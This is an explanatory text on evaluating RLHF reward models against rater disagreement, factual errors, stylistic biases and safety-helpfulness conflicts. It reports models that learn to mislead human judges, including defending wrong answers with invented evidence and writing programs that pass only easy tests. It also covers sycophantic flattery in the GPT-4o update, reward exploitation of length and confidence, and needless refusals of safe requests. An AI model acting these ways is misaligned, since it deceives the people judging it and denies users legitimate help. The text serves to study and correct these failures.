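The drop of 2.8 points for held-out raters is small, which may mean that the reward model learned mostly what the raters had in common. The held-out raters were also OpenAI contractors who had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the small drop is little evidence of how well the score would predict users' choices.

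The other reading is that the score has reached the limit set by disagreement among raters. That limit is between about 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. It is about 73% if raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%, in which case 72.4% is almost the highest possible score. It is 84% if every pair divides raters 84 to 16, a split that gives two random raters a 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, chance of agreeing. In that case the reward model is more than 11 points below the limit.

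Most comparisons have only one label, so the published figures don't show which reading is right, and they can both be true. In the example of blunt and gentle feedback, a pooled model would score 58% on both the raters in its training data and new raters from the same population. It would generalise perfectly and reach its maximum accuracy, but still rank the responses wrongly for the 40% who prefer gentle feedback.

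Agreement also varies between groups of raters and between tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 77.3% agreement among a separate group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and whose choices it did not use for training. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four people judged each pair. Their agreement averaged 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%. The best automatic judge matched people 67.4% of the time. A judge can exceed human agreement just by predicting the popular choice, which matches a random rater's choice more often than another random rater's does.

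How ties are counted also affects these figures. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports agreement of 0.72 on pairwise comparisons, but this includes half a point whenever only one rater calls a tie. An agreement rate can serve as a ceiling for preference accuracy only if both figures use the same kind of pairs and the same rule for ties.

### Separating disagreement from noise

A developer can reasonably treat minority votes as errors if raters disagree because some of them were careless, but doing so discards real preferences if the raters want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets to find out which cause of disagreement is more common. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters per pair, who scored every response from 1 to 5.

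The team looked for pairs in which raters disagreed about the better response, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters on both sides considered their choice significantly better, which is harder to explain as indifference. The public version of HelpSteer2 omitted pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who used it would have seen more consensus than there was.

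The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one. These were among the causes they found:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

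Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences, not rater error. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters could prefer either response without making a mistake.

This is good evidence that the disagreements have sensible causes, but the causes are the researchers' interpretations. When three of them labelled the same new examples, their agreement was only moderate (just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Even when a disagreement has a sensible cause, a rater might not take the same side next time, and checking that would require repeated judgements. So we can't tell from the study how much accuracy a developer could gain by knowing the user.

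The study shows that ordinary reward models fail to recognise disputed pairs. One model, trained on a single combined label for each pair to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, put two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. The team also tested whether small score gaps could pick out disputed pairs, measuring how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. The team's Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

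The size of the gap between a real reward model's scores for two responses is poor evidence of whether people disagree about them. In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote should give a small gap to a pair that divides raters, like the 0.32 in the feedback example. Majority-vote labels prevent this by recording a narrow majority as a unanimous choice. But the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote were no better at finding disputed pairs.

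### Predicting a spread of judgements

One response to these problems is to keep the comparisons but predict a range of judgements for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler of their two versions, the reward model outputs an average score μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The probability that A wins is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

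where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The other version divides the scale into ten values and predicts a probability for each.

They tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the model which criterion applied. The prompts still revealed the criterion, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With the simpler version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflicting standards in the labels.

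The team then tested the models on 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards). An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-value model preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when the team ranked responses by their average score, and in 13.4% when they ranked by the 1st percentile, the point that only 1% of a response's predicted scores fall below. The ten-value model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

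The gain came from the cautious ranking rule, since predicting a range did not help by itself. Caution makes sense when a low score means serious harm. In the birthday example, the rule would avoid the joke. But of the three wedding speeches, it would choose the plain draft because nobody values it at less than 2, even though it has the lowest average value. A cautious rule could make an assistant's writing bland by avoiding anything that some people dislike.

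Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every vote, including ties, and distinguishing slight from significant preferences. Their model matched the preference accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, at about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. It was also better at finding disputed pairs, scoring 0.62 and 0.58 on the test where guessing scores 0.5. These scores are high enough to help choose which pairs to send to more raters, but too low to tell reliably whether people disagree about a given pair.

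A related model also divides the scale into separate ratings, so its predictions can have two peaks, one for people who love a response and one for people who hate it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a way to represent disagreement between raters and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Those gains don't show that the peaks match real groups of people. The paper also treats a wide range of predicted ratings as a sign that the model is uncertain. Developers should compare that range with the votes of several raters before relying on it, because model uncertainty and disagreement between raters call for different remedies.

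### Pairwise calibrated rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. For the story feedback, models with a total weight of 0.58 should score the blunt response higher, and the rest should score the gentle one higher.

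The method doesn't need to know who the raters are or which groups they belong to. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of raters who chose each response. If three out of four chose A, the target is 0.75, not a majority label of 1.
2. Subtract the share that the current set predicts from the share observed in the data.
3. Train another reward model on what is left over, without changing the earlier models.
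4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the average squared error, then repeat from the second step.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models is enough, and that its size depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of raters. They also prove that removing outlier models need not increase the error much. Under standard assumptions, finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable, so the step-by-step method is an approximation.

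They tested it with eight reward models on each of four datasets, which were MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose votes came from models instead of people. On pairs from new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best result possible with a single score, which comes from always matching the majority's choice. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The models in each group also ranked new responses differently from one another.

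The comparison uses a weak baseline, however. A single score counted as an all-or-nothing vote for A predicts 100% support in the feedback example, when the true figure is 58%. A Bradley–Terry score gives a probability and could match the 58% exactly. Beating the all-or-nothing score therefore doesn't show that the set of models predicts vote shares better than an ordinary reward model does. The set does have an advantage when preferences form a cycle, because three equally weighted models, one for each ranking, would reproduce the two-thirds majorities where a single score would predict even splits.

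Developers can also train a separate policy for each reward model in a set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users the different policies' responses, combining them into one answer, choosing a policy that fits a user's stated preference, or picking one at random according to the weights. They caution that for highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reproducing the public's disagreement.

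Calibration to choices, like the pooled score, ignores how strongly people prefer one response over another. In the birthday example, a calibrated set would give the joke a weight of 0.6, however much it hurt the other 40%. Representing both opinions also doesn't ensure that each user gets the response they want. If the system picked the blunt feedback at random 58% of the time, users would get the response they prefer only about 51% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone got the blunt one. To do better than 58%, the system has to let users choose between the responses or use information about who is asking.

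## Checking that the score tracks factual correctness

In the examples so far, users disagreed because they wanted different things. A factual question has a right answer regardless of what people prefer, so a majority of raters can be wrong.

Raters can only penalise an error that they notice, and noticing takes time and often expertise. Suppose a user asks how to cook pasta in the mountains. One response correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The other says that it boils at a higher temperature, but it is better written. Raters who spot the error choose the correct response. Among those who miss it, 60% choose the better-written one. If a fifth of raters spot the error, the correct response wins

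0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of only 0.08. If a tenth spot it, the correct response wins 46% and the reward model learns to score the false one higher. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge would not change this.

### What overall ratings reflect

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different errors affect raters' overall judgement. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some from four language models and the rest from reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

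The ten types were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claiming abilities or opinions that a chatbot doesn't have, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring format or length requirements, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency), and self-contradiction.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the errors. The weight for each error type is the expected drop in the rating when that error is present. Refusals lowered ratings the most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Four error types had zero weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't show that raters would tolerate them.

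Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them or because they don't notice them, and two results from the study suggest that they often don't notice. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other type of error (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as less accurate, even though the instructions told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request, so a bad overall impression probably affected how they judged the facts.

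The annotators also had little time. They were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, but the study paid £0.60 for each pair of responses and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to look for every type of error in two responses.

### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues next tested whether tone affects which errors raters notice. They gave the language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and had crowdworkers mark the errors in the responses. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

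| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found | Researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the styles in opposite orders by how many errors they found. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

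The researchers labelled about 60 responses in each of five settings, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. But their findings on assertive responses differ from the crowdworkers' by too much for sampling to explain. Complex language had much less effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of responses in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language.

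Assertive responses also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, because good responses may simply sound more assertive. A reward model can't distinguish these cases, so it would learn to reward confident wording in both. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses raters considered equally good. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

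One inexpensive improvement is to have raters mark errors before they give an overall rating. Raters who did this gave ratings that were more closely related to the errors they had marked. Marking doesn't help with errors they miss.

### What InstructGPT's results cover

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on the tests OpenAI used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, on tasks limited to a given text, such as summarising an article, GPT-3 invented details in 41% of its responses and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

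The team cautioned that these two tests capture only a small part of truthfulness. Summaries are also easier for raters to check because the source text is in front of them. An invented date in a summary is much easier to catch than a wrong date in an answer about the Ottoman Empire. InstructGPT also learned from written demonstrations as well as comparisons, so the fall from 41% to 21% can't be credited to the reward model alone.

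InstructGPT still made up facts, and it sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. The team suspected that it hedged because raters had rewarded humility. Raters' liking for confidence has the opposite effect on a model's tone, but neither preference makes its statements more accurate. Hedging is useful only when the model is more likely to be wrong, and raters have to know the answer to reward it only in those cases.

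### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval of a model's output with the output's correctness, before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

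For the story questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people usually wrote when checking a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
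|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

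The size of these effects is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

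Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain.

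They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain with the other two rewards, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Together, the two studies show that the information a reward model is given matters a great deal. Accuracy improved a lot once the general reward model, trained on ordinary preferences, could compare each answer with the story.

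*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a much larger share than before training. But unverified claims also became more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark, as did empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that are literally true but misleading. An unverified claim may be true, so this result concerns unsupported statements more than false ones.

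### RewardBench 2's factuality test

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 tests directly whether a reward model prefers accurate responses. It has 475 items, which Malik and colleagues built as follows:

1. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had nine language models answer them. They also collected answers written under an instruction to include subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones.
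3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the item if the two models disagreed, which removed about 30% of items.

One item is a question about the differences between Test and one-day cricket. An inaccurate response includes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in Test matches.

The 21 leading models in the 2025 results scored between 67.4% and 87.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Even the top scorer chose a response with factual errors on about one item in eight. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score, reached 84.6%. General-purpose language models acting as judges were not reliably better, with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which studies how written guidance affects AI judges, still uses the test.

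A good average score can hide weak factual judgement. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two different preference datasets:

| Training data | Overall | Factuality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 69.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Skywork | 70.5% | 62.5% | 92.3% |

A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose the Skywork version, which is 13 points worse on facts. But part of the Tulu version's advantage on facts may come from its labels. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in the Tulu data and also helped label the benchmark, so the reward model may have learned GPT-4o's judgments about accuracy, including its mistakes.

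The test is also an imperfect measure of what reward models miss in practice. Reward models were worse at detecting errors that language models made naturally than errors made on instruction, but more than half of the items use instructed errors. Two language models also had to agree on the labels, so the test mainly covers errors that those models could detect. The researchers spot-checked the labels rather than verifying each one against a source, so a false statement could count as accurate if both models labelled it that way.

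### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its judgement, often with reasons, before choosing a response. A developer can then see whether the model detected an error or chose the accurate response for some other reason.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model and a human rater comparing two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. The first response lists economic crisis, social inequality and Enlightenment ideas, while the second mainly blames Louis XVI's weak leadership. The reward model labelled both factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human rater also chose the first, but because the second was historically inaccurate. Preference accuracy counts the reward model's choice as correct because it matches the rater's, even though the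 model missed the error.

The researchers compared the written reasons of several reward models with those of human raters. When the models chose correctly, their reasons were still flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a smaller model trained specifically for judging. These figures cover all kinds of reasons, not just factual ones. They are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the reasons matched, and the researchers checked this method on only 49 examples.

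Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model both for making the right choice and for giving reasons similar to a person's, which improved its choices on new pairs. For facts, the method still depends on the human reasons being right, so a rater who overlooks an invented date can't teach the model to notice it.

### Checking claims against sources and known answers

One way to address these problems is to check responses against a source or a known answer instead of relying on raters' impressions of truth. When Wen and colleagues trained models with known answers as the reward, correctness improved and the models' wrong responses misled people far less often. The gain from 49% to 72% in the corrected story experiment also supports checking against a source, although the reward model there was still judging general preference with the source available.

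A partial check can miss errors, as a hurried rater can. In one programming example from Wen and colleagues, a program written after RLHF passed every test its human judge tried, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program written before RLHF failed the judge's first test, but passed 58.3% of the full set. The training reward had covered only two easy tests, so it favoured programs that could pass simple checks.

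Open-ended questions rarely have a single known answer. A developer can split a response into separate claims, look for a source for each and use the share of supported claims as the reward. This reward encourages the model to say less. A response with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, while a response with three claims, all supported, scores 1.0 even if it leaves out most of what the user needs.

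Hosking and colleagues' cautious responses show how large this loss can be, although they came from an instruction rather than from training. The estimated factual error rate fell from 20.3% to 12.5%, but refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who looked only at the error rate would call this an improvement, so it is important to also track the number of correct claims and the refusal rate, and to score helpfulness separately.

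### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

Ordinary test pairs differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can choose the accurate response because it is longer or better organised. Matched pairs avoid this because the two responses differ in a single fact. *RM-Bench* (2024) made such pairs by having GPT-4o answer 519 factual prompts and then insert errors into copies of its answers. Only 183 pairs passed a human check that the original was correct and the copy contained the error, so a developer using this method should start with about three times as many prompts as the number of pairs needed.

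The following procedure adapts this method, with stricter control of tone and length:

1. Collect correct responses on the topics that users ask about, and verify them against sources. Aim for at least 200 finished pairs.
2. Copy each response and change one fact, keeping the tone and length the same. For example, change "water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains" to "water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains". Where possible, use errors that language models have actually made.
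3. Have a second person confirm that the original is true, that the copy is false and that nothing else has changed.
4. Score both versions with the same prompt and count how often the true one scores higher. With 200 pairs, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.
5. Rewrite the true version cautiously and the false version confidently, at equal length, and score them again. If accuracy falls sharply, tone is outweighing the facts.
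6. Repeat step 4 with the source text in the prompt. If accuracy rises, the reward model can recognise the error when it has the evidence, so provide sources during training as well. If it doesn't, use a separate fact check.

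## Checking helpfulness and safety when they conflict

Suppose a user writes that their landlord has changed the lock on their flat and asks how to pick it. Response A explains how to pick the lock. Response B declines, but tells the user how to challenge an illegal eviction. A rater prefers B.

The rater may have thought that A would help burglars or that B would do more to get the user home. The dataset records the choice but not the reason.

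Suppose this rater considers A 2 points more helpful than B but 3 points less safe, and adds up the differences using a weight for each criterion:

score of A − score of B = 2 × (weight of helpfulness) − 3 × (weight of safety).

If both weights are 1, the gap is −1 and the Bradley–Terry model gives B a 73% chance of winning. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 2 changes the gap to +1, which gives A the 73% chance instead. Another rater might see no danger in A and find B 1 point more helpful, which also makes the gap −1, so this rater can't be told apart from the first one using the data. But the two would disagree if they had to choose between explaining to a hobbyist how to pick a lock and refusing.

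A reward model trained on such choices learns a mixture of the two criteria, and its preference accuracy doesn't show how much weight it gives to each. Developers therefore have to test helpfulness and safety separately.

### Length, formatting and agreement as shortcuts

Raters usually can't try out a response because they don't have the user's problem, so they judge how useful it looks. Long responses often cover more, lists are easy to scan, and a response that agrees with the user can seem attentive. If these features often accompany good responses in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward the features themselves.

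*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models rely on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase that feature while changing as little else as possible. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models trained on the same public data.

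On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, and least often for lists. Both the reward models and the people strongly favoured lists, so a preference for lists isn't always a mistake.

The training data partly explains this. When only one of two responses contained a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Even the small imbalance for jargon may have been enough to teach the reward models a much stronger preference than people have.

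The team's correction adds training pairs in which the feature loses. They took pairs where neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real change in the reward models' scores on a general benchmark. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
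|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The biases on lists and sycophancy got worse because the correction went too far. Before the correction, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophantic responses was weaker. Developers should therefore measure a bias before correcting it.

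For sycophancy, matching people isn't enough, since the people in this study chose the sycophantic version about half the time.

### Corrections that cause new problems

Reward models can also learn to penalise long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

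The researchers reduced the length bias without retraining. They calculated the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of wordy and concise answers, then removed that component before the model scored each answer. The same approach worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but they found that sycophancy was too complex to remove this way.

Even if a correction removes the bias it targets, the policy may exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token in a response. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the results changed as follows:

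| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

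A developer who checked only length, or only multiple-choice accuracy, which didn't change, would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the damage appears in the responses that the policy learns to write. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to confirm success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select its best responses, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of those responses.

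Correcting several biases together might reduce this problem. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) added terms to the Bradley–Terry loss to reduce the score's dependence on a list of features. The resulting scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but accuracy on two benchmarks was only about one point higher than that of the best competing reward model. Near-zero correlation is a good result only for features unrelated to quality, and the list also included creativity and helpfulness, which developers usually want a score to reflect.

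### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

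The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher training data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

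For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.25, the candid response leads by half a point overall. At a weight of 0.75, the flattering response leads by half a point, even though the scores from both signals are the same as before.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem in different ways:

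- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it mostly measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their instructions didn't specifically mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

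OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests had focused on harm by malicious users, but here the user was at risk. A response that encourages someone's impulsive plan can score well on approval and still pass a test for dangerous content.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the problem, says a single default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. Neither post includes measurements of how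 well these plans worked.

A test for sycophancy has to separate flattery from honest agreement, since the user may be right. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) remove the user's opinion from the prompt, have the model respond again, and check whether its position changes. A model that honestly agrees with a user that their business plan is brilliant should also praise the plan when the user gives no opinion. When the researchers penalised changes of position in training, their models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training data.

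### Why harm depends on use

Safety raters have to consider what someone might do with a response, which is why OpenAI stopped asking InstructGPT's raters whether a response was "potentially harmful". The lock-picking instructions from the opening example are harmless if a tenant asked for them but would help a burglar, and the rater doesn't know who asked.

One solution is to have raters classify the request instead of predicting its consequences. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an example policy that OpenAI researchers wrote for erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each category of request has a required type of response:

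- **Comply:** the model answers normally. This covers requests to classify or translate hateful text, and stories in which a character dies by suicide.
- **Hard refusal:** the model apologises briefly and declines, for example when someone asks it to write malware.
- **Soft refusal:** the model responds with sympathy but declines to give dangerous information, for example when a user asks about methods of self-harm.

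Some requests remain hard to classify. People who labelled the same requests as an automatic classifier agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels, 90% of its hard refusals and 96% of its soft refusals. Classifying a request by its text also ignores who is asking. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model for trusted biologists in a controlled research setting might properly give information that a public assistant should withhold.

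Raters' backgrounds affect their judgements too. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Ethnicity, gender and age all helped to explain the ratings, often in combination, so looking at one characteristic at a time would miss part of the pattern.

The result of a majority vote on safety can depend on which raters a developer hires. Suppose all raters get the same instructions, and 30% of one group and 60% of another consider a joke unsafe. If the raters come equally from both groups, 45% object and the joke passes. If 80% come from the second group, 54% object and it fails.

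Raters' assumptions about the user can also make a cautious response less useful. In an experiment at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that some raters judging responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model trained on those choices could learn that the US number is part of a good response. Clearer instructions, such as telling raters to prefer a response that asks where the user is, would help, but someone has to notice the problem before writing them.

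### Measuring needless refusals

A model that refuses every request never produces dangerous content, so a developer who measures only safety may not notice that the model has become useless. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on raters' safety data had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in their test set.

The reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers because its training comparisons were imbalanced. Raters were supposed to produce and rate varied responses to safe requests, but only a third of these requests had a refusal among the low-rated responses. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to ruin the trained model. The team corrected the data by adding a refusal as a poor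 response to every safe request.

Developers can test for needless refusals with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest, a public set of such prompts, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. In 2024, Mu and colleagues reported that the model trained on the repaired data refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts they used.

The same model refused 15.3% of safe requests in an evaluation by members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written each response. This evaluation also included real conversations that a filter had flagged but the evaluators considered safe. Most of the needless refusals were therefore probably on real borderline requests, which suggests that a public test alone can make a model look less overcautious than it is. Newer models may have very different refusal rates, so a developer should collect borderline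 requests from the product's own users and repeat the test with every update.

### Separate scores, a safety limit and written rules

Developers have tried several ways to stop a single preference label from mixing helpfulness and safety. For Llama 2, Meta had raters compare responses for helpfulness and for safety in separate tasks, then trained one reward model on each set of comparisons (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Each model predicted choices about its own criterion better than the other did.

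During training, the policy received the safety score if the prompt belonged to the safety data or if the response's safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. This rule prevents a high helpfulness score from making up for a low safety score. But helpfulness doesn't count for prompts in the safety data, so a bare refusal to the locked-out tenant could score as well as a refusal with legal advice.

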